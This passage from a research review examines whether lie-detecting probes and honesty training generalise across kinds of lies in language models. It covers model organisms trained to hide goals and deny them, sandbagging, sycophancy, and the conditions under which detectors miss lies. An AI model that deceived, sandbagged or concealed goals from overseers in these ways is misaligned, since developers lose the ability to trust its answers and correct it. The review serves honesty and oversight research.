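The last figure is too optimistic because the researchers chose each best probe using the test results. Still, when they chose the best probe using half of a dataset, it ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance.

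The largest gain came on MASK scenarios about facts the model knew. The standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374, worse than guessing, while a probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure reached 0.697. In one scenario, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asks whether the company knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The standard probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest the probe may react when the model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie.

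One recommendation is that developers decide which kinds of deception worry them and build probes for those. This is reasonable for monitoring known risks, but it doesn't help with a kind of lie that nobody has anticipated.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, used more flexible detectors than linear probes. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a conversation and answer whether the assistant had lied. The examples came from 12 settings, including factual lies under pressure, sycophancy, sandbagging and false explanations of the model's own reasoning. They trained on half the types of lie and tested on the other half.

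Fine-tuning raised the detectors' AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data, but only to 0.70 to 0.75 on other types, barely better than prompting the original model with the same question. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and combining more types of lie did not improve transfer. Surface similarity between lies predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories did. For example, training on one type of lie in which a model denies having an ability helped detect deliberately weak chess play, which also involves pretending to be less capable, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

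These detectors were not linear probes, so their failure is weak evidence about whether a shared direction exists. It does show that a model trained to recognise some lies can learn the typical form of those lies, even when the training can change how the model processes the text.

### Lies trained into a model

When a prompt causes a lie, the cause is in the text the model is processing, but a goal acquired in training may leave no trace there. Cooney and colleagues therefore tested detectors on both kinds of lie. For prompted lies, they asked 31 open-weight models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, trivia questions that each model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt. They used 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying, through pressure, role-play or direct orders. For trained lies, they used their 13 model organisms, which state a belief or goal in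 their written reasoning and deny it in their answers.

Besides the instruction-pair probe, they tested a "Did-You-Lie" probe, which reads the activations where the model answers yes or no to that question. A third detector used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated follow-up questions. These are the medians:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
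|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All the detectors tended to work better on more capable models when the lies were prompted. On trained lies, the two probes could still rank responses moderately well but lost most of their balanced accuracy, so unsuitable cut-offs caused part of the drop. A separate language model that read the organisms' reasoning did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies that showed up in that reasoning.

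The instruction-pair probe failed on one kind of lie even without fine-tuning. Cooney and colleagues took the instructions for an organism that hides its knowledge of the user's gender and put them in the prompt of an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B. The probe still had a balanced accuracy of only 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68. The Did-You-Lie probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on this prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its lower accuracy on the fine-tuned organism.

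### Instructed and spontaneous lies

A deployed model usually has no instruction to lie, so detectors need to transfer to spontaneous lies. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B scenarios containing a fact and a question about it. In one set, Luikham instructed the model to be honest, to make something up or to leave something out. In the other, the model had only an incentive to deceive, and a language model judged whether Llama had deceived.

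Probes trained on instructed lies had a balanced accuracy of 0.893 on spontaneous ones, compared with 0.934 for probes trained on spontaneous lies. The latter scored 0.980 on instructed lies. The directions for the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, where about 0.01 would be expected by chance. But probes trained on instructed examples were poor at identifying the type of lie, correctly labelling only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

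Luikham also steered the model by subtracting the direction for instructed omission, which lowered the average omission score in the spontaneous scenarios from 49.7 to 17.4 out of 100. Subtracting the direction for spontaneous omission instead lowered it to 14.0. This is some of the more direct evidence that different ways of eliciting a lie engage a common mechanism, although it comes from one model. However, the most effective steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where probes could barely detect spontaneous deception (balanced accuracy 0.530).

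*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a much less encouraging result. Its lie detector for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.98 on a mixture of instructed and spontaneous lies. The detector separated the instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly but flagged only 2% of the spontaneous ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 9%. A high average score can therefore hide an almost complete failure on spontaneous lies, which matter most in deployment. The paper describes the missed lies as subtle, so the contrast with Luikham's results may partly reflect how blatant the lies were.

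### Falsity, instructions, personas and phrasing

In most of these datasets, a lie differs from an honest answer in several ways. It is false, and it may also follow an instruction to lie, suit a character the model is playing, or contain phrases typical of lies. A probe can succeed by detecting any of these features, but it will then fail on lies that lack the one it learned.

von Klinski and colleagues separated falsity from the prompt in their tests of role-play. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, which answered factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the character's prompt. In the second, the researchers placed both the true and the false answer after the character's prompt.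 These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training data for the probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Role-play with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" after honest and deceptive answers | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
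| True and false facts in a chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| The same, plus questions where the prompt demands a wrong answer | 0.980 | 0.976 |

Scores fell most for two probes whose training examples used different prompts for honesty and deception. The probes that kept their performance better were trained on true and false answers to the same or similar prompts, so they could not use the prompt to tell the answers apart. The best probe's training data also included true answers that disobeyed an instruction. Obedience had misled the truth and honesty probes on the formatting test, where the instruction-pair probe (0.170) and the Did-You-Lie probe (0.141) also got the answers almost backwards.

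Obedience doesn't explain all of the probes' failures. On Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe handled the formatting test and the researchers' two other tests almost perfectly, yet scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that probes probably rely on other misleading features that nobody has identified.

Al Zami and colleagues found a clear case of a direction that followed phrasing, detecting denials of knowledge whether or not they were true. They had Llama play characters who know an answer but deny knowing it, and subtracted the average activation for honest characters from the average for these characters. On the hazardous questions, the resulting direction flagged 88% of the lies, nearly all of which were denials, and 95% of the honest denials, but none of the honest replies that claimed knowledge.

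One test controlled for wording by comparing 78 lies with 112 honest replies, all of which read "I do not know the answer." Random directions sometimes had AUROCs as high as 0.733 on these replies, perhaps because the preceding questions differed. Three directions based on role-play did no better, at 0.712 to 0.721. The ordinary instruction-pair probe at the same layer reached 0.779.

They also built a direction based on whether the model knows the answer. They took 60 questions that Llama could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places, and put the same denials after both sets. Because the denials were the same, the difference in average activations had to come from the questions. This direction scored 0.793 on the identical replies, although it was built without any lies that the model had written. It also worked on Mistral, but it barely exceeded the random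 directions on Qwen and failed on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies. The questions behind the lies and the honest denials still differed, so their subject matter may account for part of these scores. Even so, the activations seem to contain a modest signal, separate from the wording, that a denial is false.

### How much do bad labels explain?

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. If they are right, some good detectors may have scored badly because the supposed lies in the tests were mistakes, sincere beliefs or role-play.

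The labels do have serious problems. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check Liars' Bench's wrong answers to hazardous questions. It disagreed with 34% of the labels on Llama's supposed lies and 13% of those on its honest answers. Suppose that every disagreement is a random labelling error. If a is the share of wrong labels among the lies and b the share among the honest answers, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of:

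1 − (a + b)/2 = 1 − (0.34 + 0.13)/2 = 0.765

A score of 0.75 on this dataset could therefore be excellent. But random errors push the AUROC towards 0.5, not below it, so a score like 0.31 must have a systematic cause, such as a probe that detects obedience or phrasing.

Hopkins and colleagues changed about a quarter of their labels after a second check, and 46% of the labels for one form of sycophancy. Random errors cannot be common in the final labels, since the detectors predicted those labels with an AUROC of 0.95 on the types of lie they were trained on. The errors could still be systematic. For instance, if the labels counted every change of answer as a lie, a detector could score well by spotting changes of answer. Hopkins and colleagues also suggest that role-play may change a model's beliefs, and that a model may have no access to the real reasons for its answers. Their results on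 sycophancy, role-play and unfaithful reasoning are therefore weak evidence against a shared signal for lying. Detectors trained on other types of lie also did not work on sandbagging, which is stronger evidence because a model that denies an ability it has already shown is a clearer case of lying.

The same objection weakens the role-play results. A flat-earther character who says the Earth is flat isn't lying, and when the researchers had that character give the true answer, that answer was arguably the lie. Von Klinski and colleagues avoid the problem by defining a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. The low scores show that a probe doesn't track those ordinary beliefs, but not that it misses lies. The failure still matters to users who receive the false claims. The formatting test is less open to this objection because it uses simple arithmetic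 and no character, although the researchers supplied the answers.

It is also unclear whether models trained to lie believe their statements are false. Most earlier model organisms used Llama 3.3 70B, which gives unreliable answers about itself. When Cooney and colleagues asked the standard version 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden goals and training, it falsely confessed on four. Their Qwen organisms are better evidence. The prompted gender test is better still, because the prompt stated the user's gender, so the model had the information it denied having. Incorrect labels are therefore unlikely to explain the instruction-pair probe's failure on that test.

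### Broader training data

If different kinds of lie share a signal that probes miss because their training data are too narrow, a probe trained on many kinds of lie should find it. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. A reader could identify nearly all the lies from the conversation or common knowledge, such as when an assistant misreported a tool's output. They then tested the probes on lies that a reader could not identify from the text alone.

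Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on seven of Cooney and colleagues' organisms and an eighth that they built themselves. Each organism denied having a hidden goal, sometimes falsely and sometimes truthfully. Their main probe was a small transformer that read several layers and tokens, and they retrained it on each organism's activations. Its AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a secret about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately fails at mathematics. The median was 0.908, compared with 0.75 for the probes in Cooney and colleagues' study. The comparison isn't exact, because Hollinsworth and colleagues selected their examples differently and kept only lies that a reader of the model's reasoning also flagged.

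This result suggests that most of these organisms were lying and that the earlier probes had missed it. The researchers also tried a simpler measure, asking an organism whether it had responded truthfully and comparing the probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes". That comparison alone had a median AUROC of 0.913, which supports this interpretation because it would be surprising if the organisms had no internal record of their goals.

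The mathematics organism may not have believed that it had its goal. When the conversation included an example of the organism failing deliberately, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. However, the example also meant that the denial contradicted the conversation, as the lies in the probe's training data do.

Simpler probes transferred well too. Models developed in China sometimes repeat official positions that contradict what they say at other times. In all but the smallest model tested, four probe designs, including one that averaged the scores of linear probes at different layers, separated clearly false political answers from clearly truthful ones with AUROCs of at least 0.98. On tests of agents that secretly pursued a second task, probe performance kept improving as the training set grew to its full size of about 153,000 conversations. Moustafa and colleagues saw no benefit from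 mixing fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, but they used only 1,000 examples, so the smaller dataset may explain the difference.

A probe that needs 28 sources of training data could be combining many separate signals, so these results don't show that there is a single honesty direction. But they weaken the case that a probe can't detect a kind of lie without training on examples of it. This makes the range of lies punished in honesty training an important variable.

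One model organism shows a limit that broader training data may not remove. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company but behave normally with free-tier customers. The probe caught 94% of the model's lies when it denied this goal to business customers, while flagging 2% of honest answers, but caught only 2% of the same denials to free-tier customers. The researchers suggest that the character the model adopts with free-tier customers doesn't believe it has the goal. If so, a developer who questions the model in a setting like that could receive a sincere denial and learn nothing about the lies it tells elsewhere.

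## How a training step on one lie changes another

If a probe trained on one kind of lie also detects another, the two have something in common inside the model. But whether training against the first also weakens the second depends on how the weights change. For one small training step, we can use calculus to work out the effect on the second kind of lie.

### One step in one layer

Most of the work in a transformer layer is matrix multiplication. The layer takes a list of numbers x, computed from the text so far, and multiplies it by a weight matrix W to get an output z:

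z = Wx

Suppose the model has just lied and the loss is high as a result. Let δ be the gradient of the loss at z, a list that gives how fast the loss rises as each entry of z rises. Raising the weight in row i and column j by a tiny amount raises entry i of z by xⱼ times that amount, and so raises the loss by δᵢxⱼ times that amount. The gradient for the whole matrix is the table of all these products, written δxᵀ. A training step subtracts a small multiple of it, and the multiple η is called the learning rate:

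W → W − η δxᵀ

Now give the updated layer a different input x′, from a prompt where the model tends to tell another lie. The layer's output changes by:

Δz′ = −η δ(xᵀx′) = −η (x · x′) δ

Let L′ be the loss on this second lie and δ′ its gradient at the layer's output. To first order, meaning that the formula ignores effects that become negligible for very small steps, the loss changes by:

ΔL′ ≈ δ′ · Δz′ = −η (δ · δ′)(x · x′)

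The second factor, x · x′, measures whether the two lies look alike to the layer. The first, δ · δ′, measures whether they need the same correction. Normally both must be positive for training on one lie to reduce the other. For example, let x = (2, 1), δ = (1, 0) and η = 0.01. The step lowers the loss on the first lie by 0.05 and has these effects on four others:

| x′ | δ′ | x · x′ | δ · δ′ | Change in loss |
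|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | −0.03 |
| (2, −1) | (0, 1) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, −1) | (−1, 0) | 3 | −1 | +0.03 |
| (−1, 2) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the third row, correcting one lie makes the other more likely. This could happen with real lies. Training a model not to invent answers teaches it to say that it doesn't know, while correcting false claims of ignorance teaches it to answer. The two corrections push the output in opposite directions, at least in the last layers, which determine the model's words.

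A shared direction affects the result through x · x′. Let v be a direction of length 1, let s and s′ be the scores of the two inputs along it, and let r and r′ be what is left of each input after subtracting that component. Then:

x · x′ = ss′ + r · r′

If both lies score 3 along v and have nothing else in common, the dot product is 9, so correcting one affects the other, even if v had no effect on the model's answers before. The step changes W so that any input with a nonzero score along v now shifts the output. Training can therefore make the model use a direction that a probe could already read but the model didn't use before.

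Lies are less likely to share the correction δ, because it contains only changes that affect the answer. Ying and colleagues found that the general truth direction steered answers less effectively than domain-specific directions did, so two lies may need different corrections even when one probe detects both.

The remainders r and r′ also matter because activations for unrelated texts tend to be similar. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) reports an average cosine similarity between final-layer activations for different samples of 0.61 in Pythia 2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5 3B. A training step also acts on what all texts have in common, which a probe can exclude, so part of the step's effect reaches nearly every input.

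Tomihari proves that if none of these dot products is negative, the part of the update that depends only on them favours the rewarded token over every other token in any context. This transfer is crude because rewarding an honest "No" also pushes the model towards "No" on prompts where "No" is the lie. Other parts of the update can counteract this, since they depend on how each input affects the earlier layers.

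### From one layer to the whole network

Every weight matrix contributes terms of the same form, one for each pair of tokens from the two texts. Their sum is the dot product of two long lists, the gradients g and g′ of the two losses with respect to all the weights:

ΔL′ ≈ −η g · g′

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the effect on the model's log probabilities into three factors:

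Δ log π(x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x)

G is the gap between the model's probabilities on the training example and the target probabilities. K is the neural tangent kernel, which compares how the weights affect the model's raw output scores on the two inputs. A converts changes in raw scores into changes in log probability. Ren and Sutherland illustrate the formula with a network that recognises handwritten digits. Training on a picture of a 4 also makes the network more likely to label a 9 as a 4, because the two digits look alike, but has little effect on how it labels digits that look different.

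The formula is accurate for one small step, but fine-tuning takes many. As the weights move, the gradients and the kernel change, so later steps can have different effects from the first. Most developers also use Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight, so the plain dot product is no longer exact.

The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to Adam and tested it on 14 language tasks. When a task was phrased as filling in a missing word, fine-tuning often behaved as a fixed kernel would predict. In the fine-tuning runs in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025), the kernel changed in size but hardly in direction, with a cosine similarity to the original above 0.99. However, this cosine depends mostly on the kernel's largest entries,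 so the entries that link common lies to rare ones could change a lot without affecting it much.

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, point out that fine-tuning does not always stay in the linear regime. They add a penalty for moving away from the original weights. Without it, their upper limit on how far the weights can move grows in proportion to training time. The penalty makes that limit level off, but their limit on the error of the linear approximation still grows as training continues. A developer who trains lightly can therefore rely on the formula more than one who trains until common lies have almost disappeared.

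### How far a shared shift reaches

The following numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. The log-odds of a lie with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). They are 0 at 50%, and they fall by 2.3 each time the odds become ten times smaller. Suppose that the log-odds of every lie are the sum of two parts:

log-odds of lie i = S + Cᵢ

S is the same for all lies and could represent a general readiness to deceive. Cᵢ covers everything else that makes lie i more or less likely in its own situation.

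Training takes a common lie from 50% to 1%, which lowers its log-odds by 4.6. Some of that shift comes from lowering S and the rest from lowering the common lie's own C. Only the change in S affects other lies. If half the shift is shared, for instance, the log-odds of every other lie fall by 2.3:

| Shared part of the shift | Common lie | Rare answer | Likely lie in an unsampled situation |
|---|---|---|---|
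| Before training | 50% | 1 in 1 million | 90% |
| A tenth | 1% | 1 in 1.6 million | 85% |
| Half | 1% | 1 in 10 million | 47.5% |
| All | 1% | 1 in 99 million | 8.3% |

If half the shift is shared, a lie that used to appear about 1,000 times in a billion answers now appears about 100 times, and the model still lies almost half the time in the unsampled situation. If only a tenth is shared, training barely affects either lie. The developer's own tests show the same fall from 50% to 1% in both cases, so they cannot measure how much of the shift was shared.

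More training would help, but it would take a very large amount. If half the shift is shared, the developer would have to lower the common lie's log-odds by 13.6 to bring the 90% lie down to 1%. The model would then tell the common lie about once in 794,000 answers.

The assumption that S has the same weight in every lie tends to overstate how much training on some lies changes others. Under the one-step formula, a lie changes less the more its activations and correction differ from those of the training examples.

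### Why the pressure fades

Training is unlikely to reduce a common lie to one in 794,000 answers, because each reduction weakens the pressure for the next. Suppose a model answers a prompt with a lie with probability p, for a reward of 0, and otherwise answers honestly, for a reward of 1. Its average reward is 1 − p. If u is the log-odds of the lie, lowering u raises the average reward at the rate p(1 − p), which is how strongly reward training pushes against the lie.

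Supervised training instead supplies an honest answer and uses the loss −log(1 − p), which falls at the rate p as u falls. The two methods compare as follows:

| Probability of the lie | Push from reward training | Push from an honest example |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

Training on an answer that was already honest changes the model little with either method. In Ren and Sutherland's formula, the gap G between the model's probabilities and the target is nearly zero for such an answer, so the training step has almost no effect on any other input. At least one experiment on honesty training showed the same pattern.

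If the log-odds move in proportion to the push from reward training, lowering the probability of the lie from 50% to 1% takes 108 units of training time. Going from 1% to 0.1% takes another 905 units, and going from 0.1% to 0.01% takes about 9,000 more. Reaching one in 794,000 takes over 7,000 times as long as reaching 1%. Developers can raise the learning rate, but this also magnifies the effect of all the other examples.

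*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for reward training: as any one outcome, good or bad, approaches certainty, the gradient shrinks at least in proportion to the probability left for the others. A prompt on which the model lies 99.9% of the time gives almost as small a gradient as one on which it lies 0.1% of the time. A theorem in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) shows that if a prompt's rewards hardly vary between answers, its expected gradient is close to zero, however low those rewards are. With a limited number of samples, the gradient can disappear completely. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) explains that when a reward method compares several answers to the same prompt and all of them are wrong, the model learns nothing from them.

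Partial credit for evasive answers might also teach a model to evade every difficult question. Something similar happened when Arora and colleagues trained a small network to solve mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, 0.4 for retreating to a safe square and 0 for failing. Under two standard training methods, the network soon learned to retreat every time.

Arora and colleagues maximise the logarithm of the probability of success, combined with the logarithm of the probability of avoiding errors, which keeps the gradient large when the model nearly always fails or retreats. When the only outcomes are lies and honest answers, the objective becomes log(1 − p), which gives the same push as the honest examples in the table. It helps with prompts on which the model almost always lies, provided that some sampled answers are honest, but it doesn't help remove the last rare lies.

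*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) introduces RePULSe, a method that targets rare outputs. It trains a second model to find bad outputs that the first model could still produce, then lowers the probability of those outputs. The method therefore doesn't depend on the first model happening to produce them during training.

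Zhao and colleagues tested this on DistilGPT2, a small, old model, with the prompt "This man is a" and answers of at most two tokens. Because the answers were so short, the researchers could calculate the exact probability of a bad one, which they defined using a list of mostly swear words. Standard reward training lowered this probability quickly at first, then made little further progress. RePULSe continued to reduce it, to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

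In the two-outcome model, lowering the log probability of a lie that another model has found produces a gradient of size 1 − p, where p is the probability of the lie, so the gradient is larger for rarer lies. This training could help with rare answers to known prompts, but not with situations that were never sampled, and it still requires a grader that recognises the lies.

Penalizing lies written by hand can make a model less honest. Ren and Sutherland describe a squeezing effect: when training lowers an output's probability, most of that probability moves to whichever other output was already the most likely. Suppose a model gives an honest answer 30% of the time, a common lie 69% and a rare lie 1%. One large step against the rare lie alone, with a learning rate of 1 on the raw scores (logits), changes these figures to 22.7%, 77.1% and 0.2%. The rare lie almost disappears, but the total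 probability of lying rises from 70% to 77.3%. The effect is strongest when the penalized output was already unlikely, which is often the case for text that the model didn't write itself. Rewarding the honest answer at the same time counteracts the effect.

### Fine-tuning as a fixed vector

The one-step formula also suggests how training could change a model's behaviour on all inputs. A step on x adds −η(x · x′)δ to the layer's output for x′. If most activations have similar, positive dot products with one another, the step adds roughly the same vector to the output for most inputs. Training on many examples with similar corrections would then be much like steering the model with one fixed vector.

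In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in Gemma 3 12B. They studied cases where a model draws conclusions that its training data never state. For instance, they trained the model to choose risky options that were never labelled as risky, then tested whether it would describe itself as a risk-taker. In other tasks, the model had to name a city from its distances to other places, or describe a function from examples of its inputs and outputs.

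They trained the model with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For most of their analysis, they changed only one layer. They compared what this addition contributed at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Across both texts, the contributions nearly always lay along one line, with cosine similarities close to 1 or −1.

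Wang and colleagues also trained a single vector from scratch and added it to the activations, at the last token or at the tokens of the code name, depending on the task. This worked at least as well as LoRA in the tasks described above. They suggest that the model already represents the relevant concept, such as risk, and that training finds a vector that moves the activations towards it. If honesty training found a vector for honesty in this way, it could also affect lies on subjects absent from the training examples.

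However, at least in the function task, training with different random seeds produced vectors with low cosine similarity, so different vectors can produce the same behaviour in training. The vector learned in honesty training may not match a probe's honesty direction, and different vectors could have different effects on unseen lies.

In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) worked out when changing a model's weights is equivalent to changing its activations. Changing a matrix by ΔW changes its output for an input x by (ΔW)x, so adding (ΔW)x to the output has the same effect. This shift usually depends on the input, and steering with a fixed vector is the special case where it does not. For the feed-forward part of a layer, they show that small changes to most of the weights have the same form as small changes to the incoming activations. Changes to the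 last matrix do not have this form, but adding a vector after the feed-forward part can reproduce them.

Adila and colleagues also compared full fine-tuning with training just one vector per layer, on six reasoning and language tasks. Across four models with 1 to 8 billion weights, average accuracy was 1.7 to 4.7 percentage points lower with the vectors. The largest gap on a single task was 11.8 points, for Qwen 3 4B on ListOps, a test of nested list operations. Fixed vectors can therefore reproduce much, but not all, of what fine-tuning achieves. The researchers caution that their equivalence holds for small changes and may break down for large ones. They measured accuracy on the trained tasks, so their results do not show whether the two methods would have the same effect on unfamiliar prompts.

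### Fixes that stay in one context

Even a fixed vector can change a model's behaviour in some situations and not others. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Adding the same vector to the last token of every prompt was enough to produce this conditional behaviour on new examples of the same kind, although the model couldn't reliably report that it had a trigger.

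Attention may explain this. The model computes a query for each token and compares it with a key from each earlier token to determine where to take information from. The fixed vector may change the last token's query so that it matches the trigger's key, which is there to match only when the prompt contains the trigger. Consistent with this, the trigger stopped working when Wang and colleagues restored the original queries in every layer. Honesty training could similarly add the same vector everywhere but make the model honest only when a prompt contains features typical of the training set.

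Training on other subjects can also confine a fix to one context. Suppose that a layer computes the log-odds of a lie as w · x, where x has three entries: one for a feature that all lies share, one for coding and one for medicine. A lie about code has x = (1, 1, 0), a medical lie has x = (1, 0, 1), and a lie in an unsampled situation has x = (1, 0, 0). Training has to lower the log-odds of the coding lie by 1. In a linear model like this one, gradient descent makes the smallest change to w that achieves this, which is (−0.5, −0.5, 0). The log-odds of the other two lies each fall by 0.5.

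Now suppose that the same training run keeps the medical lie at its original level, perhaps because graders miss it and continue to reward reassuring answers. The smallest suitable change to w becomes (−1/3, −2/3, 1/3). The coding lie improves by as much as before, while the lie in the unsampled situation improves by only a third. More generally, if the data hold n other contexts in place, the change in the unsampled situation is:

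−1 / (n + 2)

With nine such contexts, the value is −0.09. Training has made the model honest about code but has hardly changed the shared feature. The effect on rare lies therefore depends on the whole training mixture, including examples unrelated to honesty. Correcting lies in many contexts pushes the shared feature in the same direction each time, whereas correcting them in only one makes a local fix easier.

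### Measured gradient similarity

Researchers can measure the dot products in the one-step formula. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared gradients for two sets of training examples that taught Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct the same insecure code. In one set, the user made an ordinary request, and in the other the user said that the flaws were for teaching or research. Gradients from the same set were often similar, but gradients from different sets were often perpendicular or opposed, despite the identical code.

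This suggests that the context of an answer can change what a model learns from it. However, Giordani measured the gradients of only one weight matrix and mean-centred them before comparing them. If he subtracted the average gradient of all the examples, this would exaggerate the opposition. For example, the gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Subtracting their average, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. The original gradients may therefore have been much more similar than the centred ones.

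In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between quite different kinds of bad output. Some models fine-tuned on insecure code also start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The researchers multiplied the similarity of the output gradients by the similarity of the activations, as in the one-step formula, and summed the results over layers. To save computation, they used compressed gradients from only the last four transformer blocks.

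They compared 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with harmful answers from each fine-tuned model. These AUROCs show how well gradient similarity to the harmful answers separated the insecure examples from the secure ones:

| Model | Before training on insecure code | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

Before training, the gradients showed almost no link in Qwen and a slight link in the wrong direction in Mistral. A developer who checked them then would have had little warning that training on insecure code could lead to harmful answers elsewhere. The link in Mistral became strong only after fine-tuning, which suggests that training changed the relevant part of the kernel. The earlier layers might still have contained a link that this method missed.

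Gradients measured in advance were more useful for a less indirect problem. Reddy and colleagues used a small Qwen model to score 939,343 ordinary fine-tuning examples by how similar their gradients were to those of unsafe answers. They removed the 20% with the highest scores, trained three small models on the rest and tested the models with prompts designed to bypass their safeguards. These are the success rates of the attacks:

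| Model | All examples | Filtered by gradient | Filtered by a language model's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 37% | 47.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 30% | 39% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 41% | 46% |

The gradients identified examples that weakened safety, even though most looked harmless, so similarity before training predicts some side effects. Removing more data did not always help, and with 40% removed, the attack success rate for Llama rose back to 39%.

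Neither study measured gradients for lies. Reddy and colleagues suggest using their method to find training examples that reinforce sycophancy, but they tested only general safety. Comparing the gradients of factual, sycophantic and other lies would show more directly than a probe whether a training step against one kind should reduce the others. The insecure-code results suggest that researchers would need to repeat this comparison during training.

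## Honesty training tested on lies it did not include

Researchers can use gradients to estimate which other lies a training step should reduce, but the direct test is to train a model against some lies and then count others. Several groups have done this since late 2025, mostly with lies that the model tells often in the test setting, because counting rare lies requires many more answers. To confirm that training had halved the rate of a lie told once in a million answers, researchers would need about 30 million answers from before training, containing roughly 30 lies, and 30 million from after it, containing roughly 15. The experiments therefore give more evidence about lies that are likely in unfamiliar situations than about rare lies in response to familiar prompts.

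### Training against unrelated lies

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, which compared ways of making dishonest models more honest. All five test settings put pressure on the model to lie, and in three of them the researchers had trained it to lie. The honesty training used material unrelated to these settings. In one kind of example, the model wrote a reply that deceived a user, the user asked about it, and the researchers trained the model only on the honest admission that followed.

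The average share of honest answers across the five settings rose from 27% to 52%. Samuel Marks, whose group ran the study, points out that this effect was indirect. The researchers trained a model to lie about a particular fact, then trained it to be honest about other things, and it lied less about the original fact.

Some accounts give a higher figure. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary on a course website, says honesty fine-tuning produced an increase from 27% to 65%. A newsletter, *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025*, reports that fine-tuning alone reached 52% and that combining it with certain prompts reached 65%. Marks also gives 52% for the training, so 65% overstates what training achieved by itself.

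An improvement of this size matters much less for a rare lie than for a common one. If every answer that wasn't honest was a lie, the odds of lying fell from 73:27 to 48:52, a factor of 2.9. The same factor would reduce a lie told once in a million answers to once in 2.9 million, so a billion answers would still contain about 340 such lies. The factor for rare lies could be quite different, since this one comes from an average over five settings.

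Part of the gain may be unrelated to honesty. Any further training can weaken a behavior that earlier fine-tuning added, and in three of the settings, fine-tuning had added the lying. Some of the original answers may also not have been lies. Cooney and colleagues found that models trained to say false things often can't be shown to believe the opposite.

The Anthropic group also tried probes and steering with honesty vectors, but these worked less well than simple prompting and fine-tuning. The group tested steering as an alternative to fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't show whether fine-tuning itself moved activations along an honesty direction.

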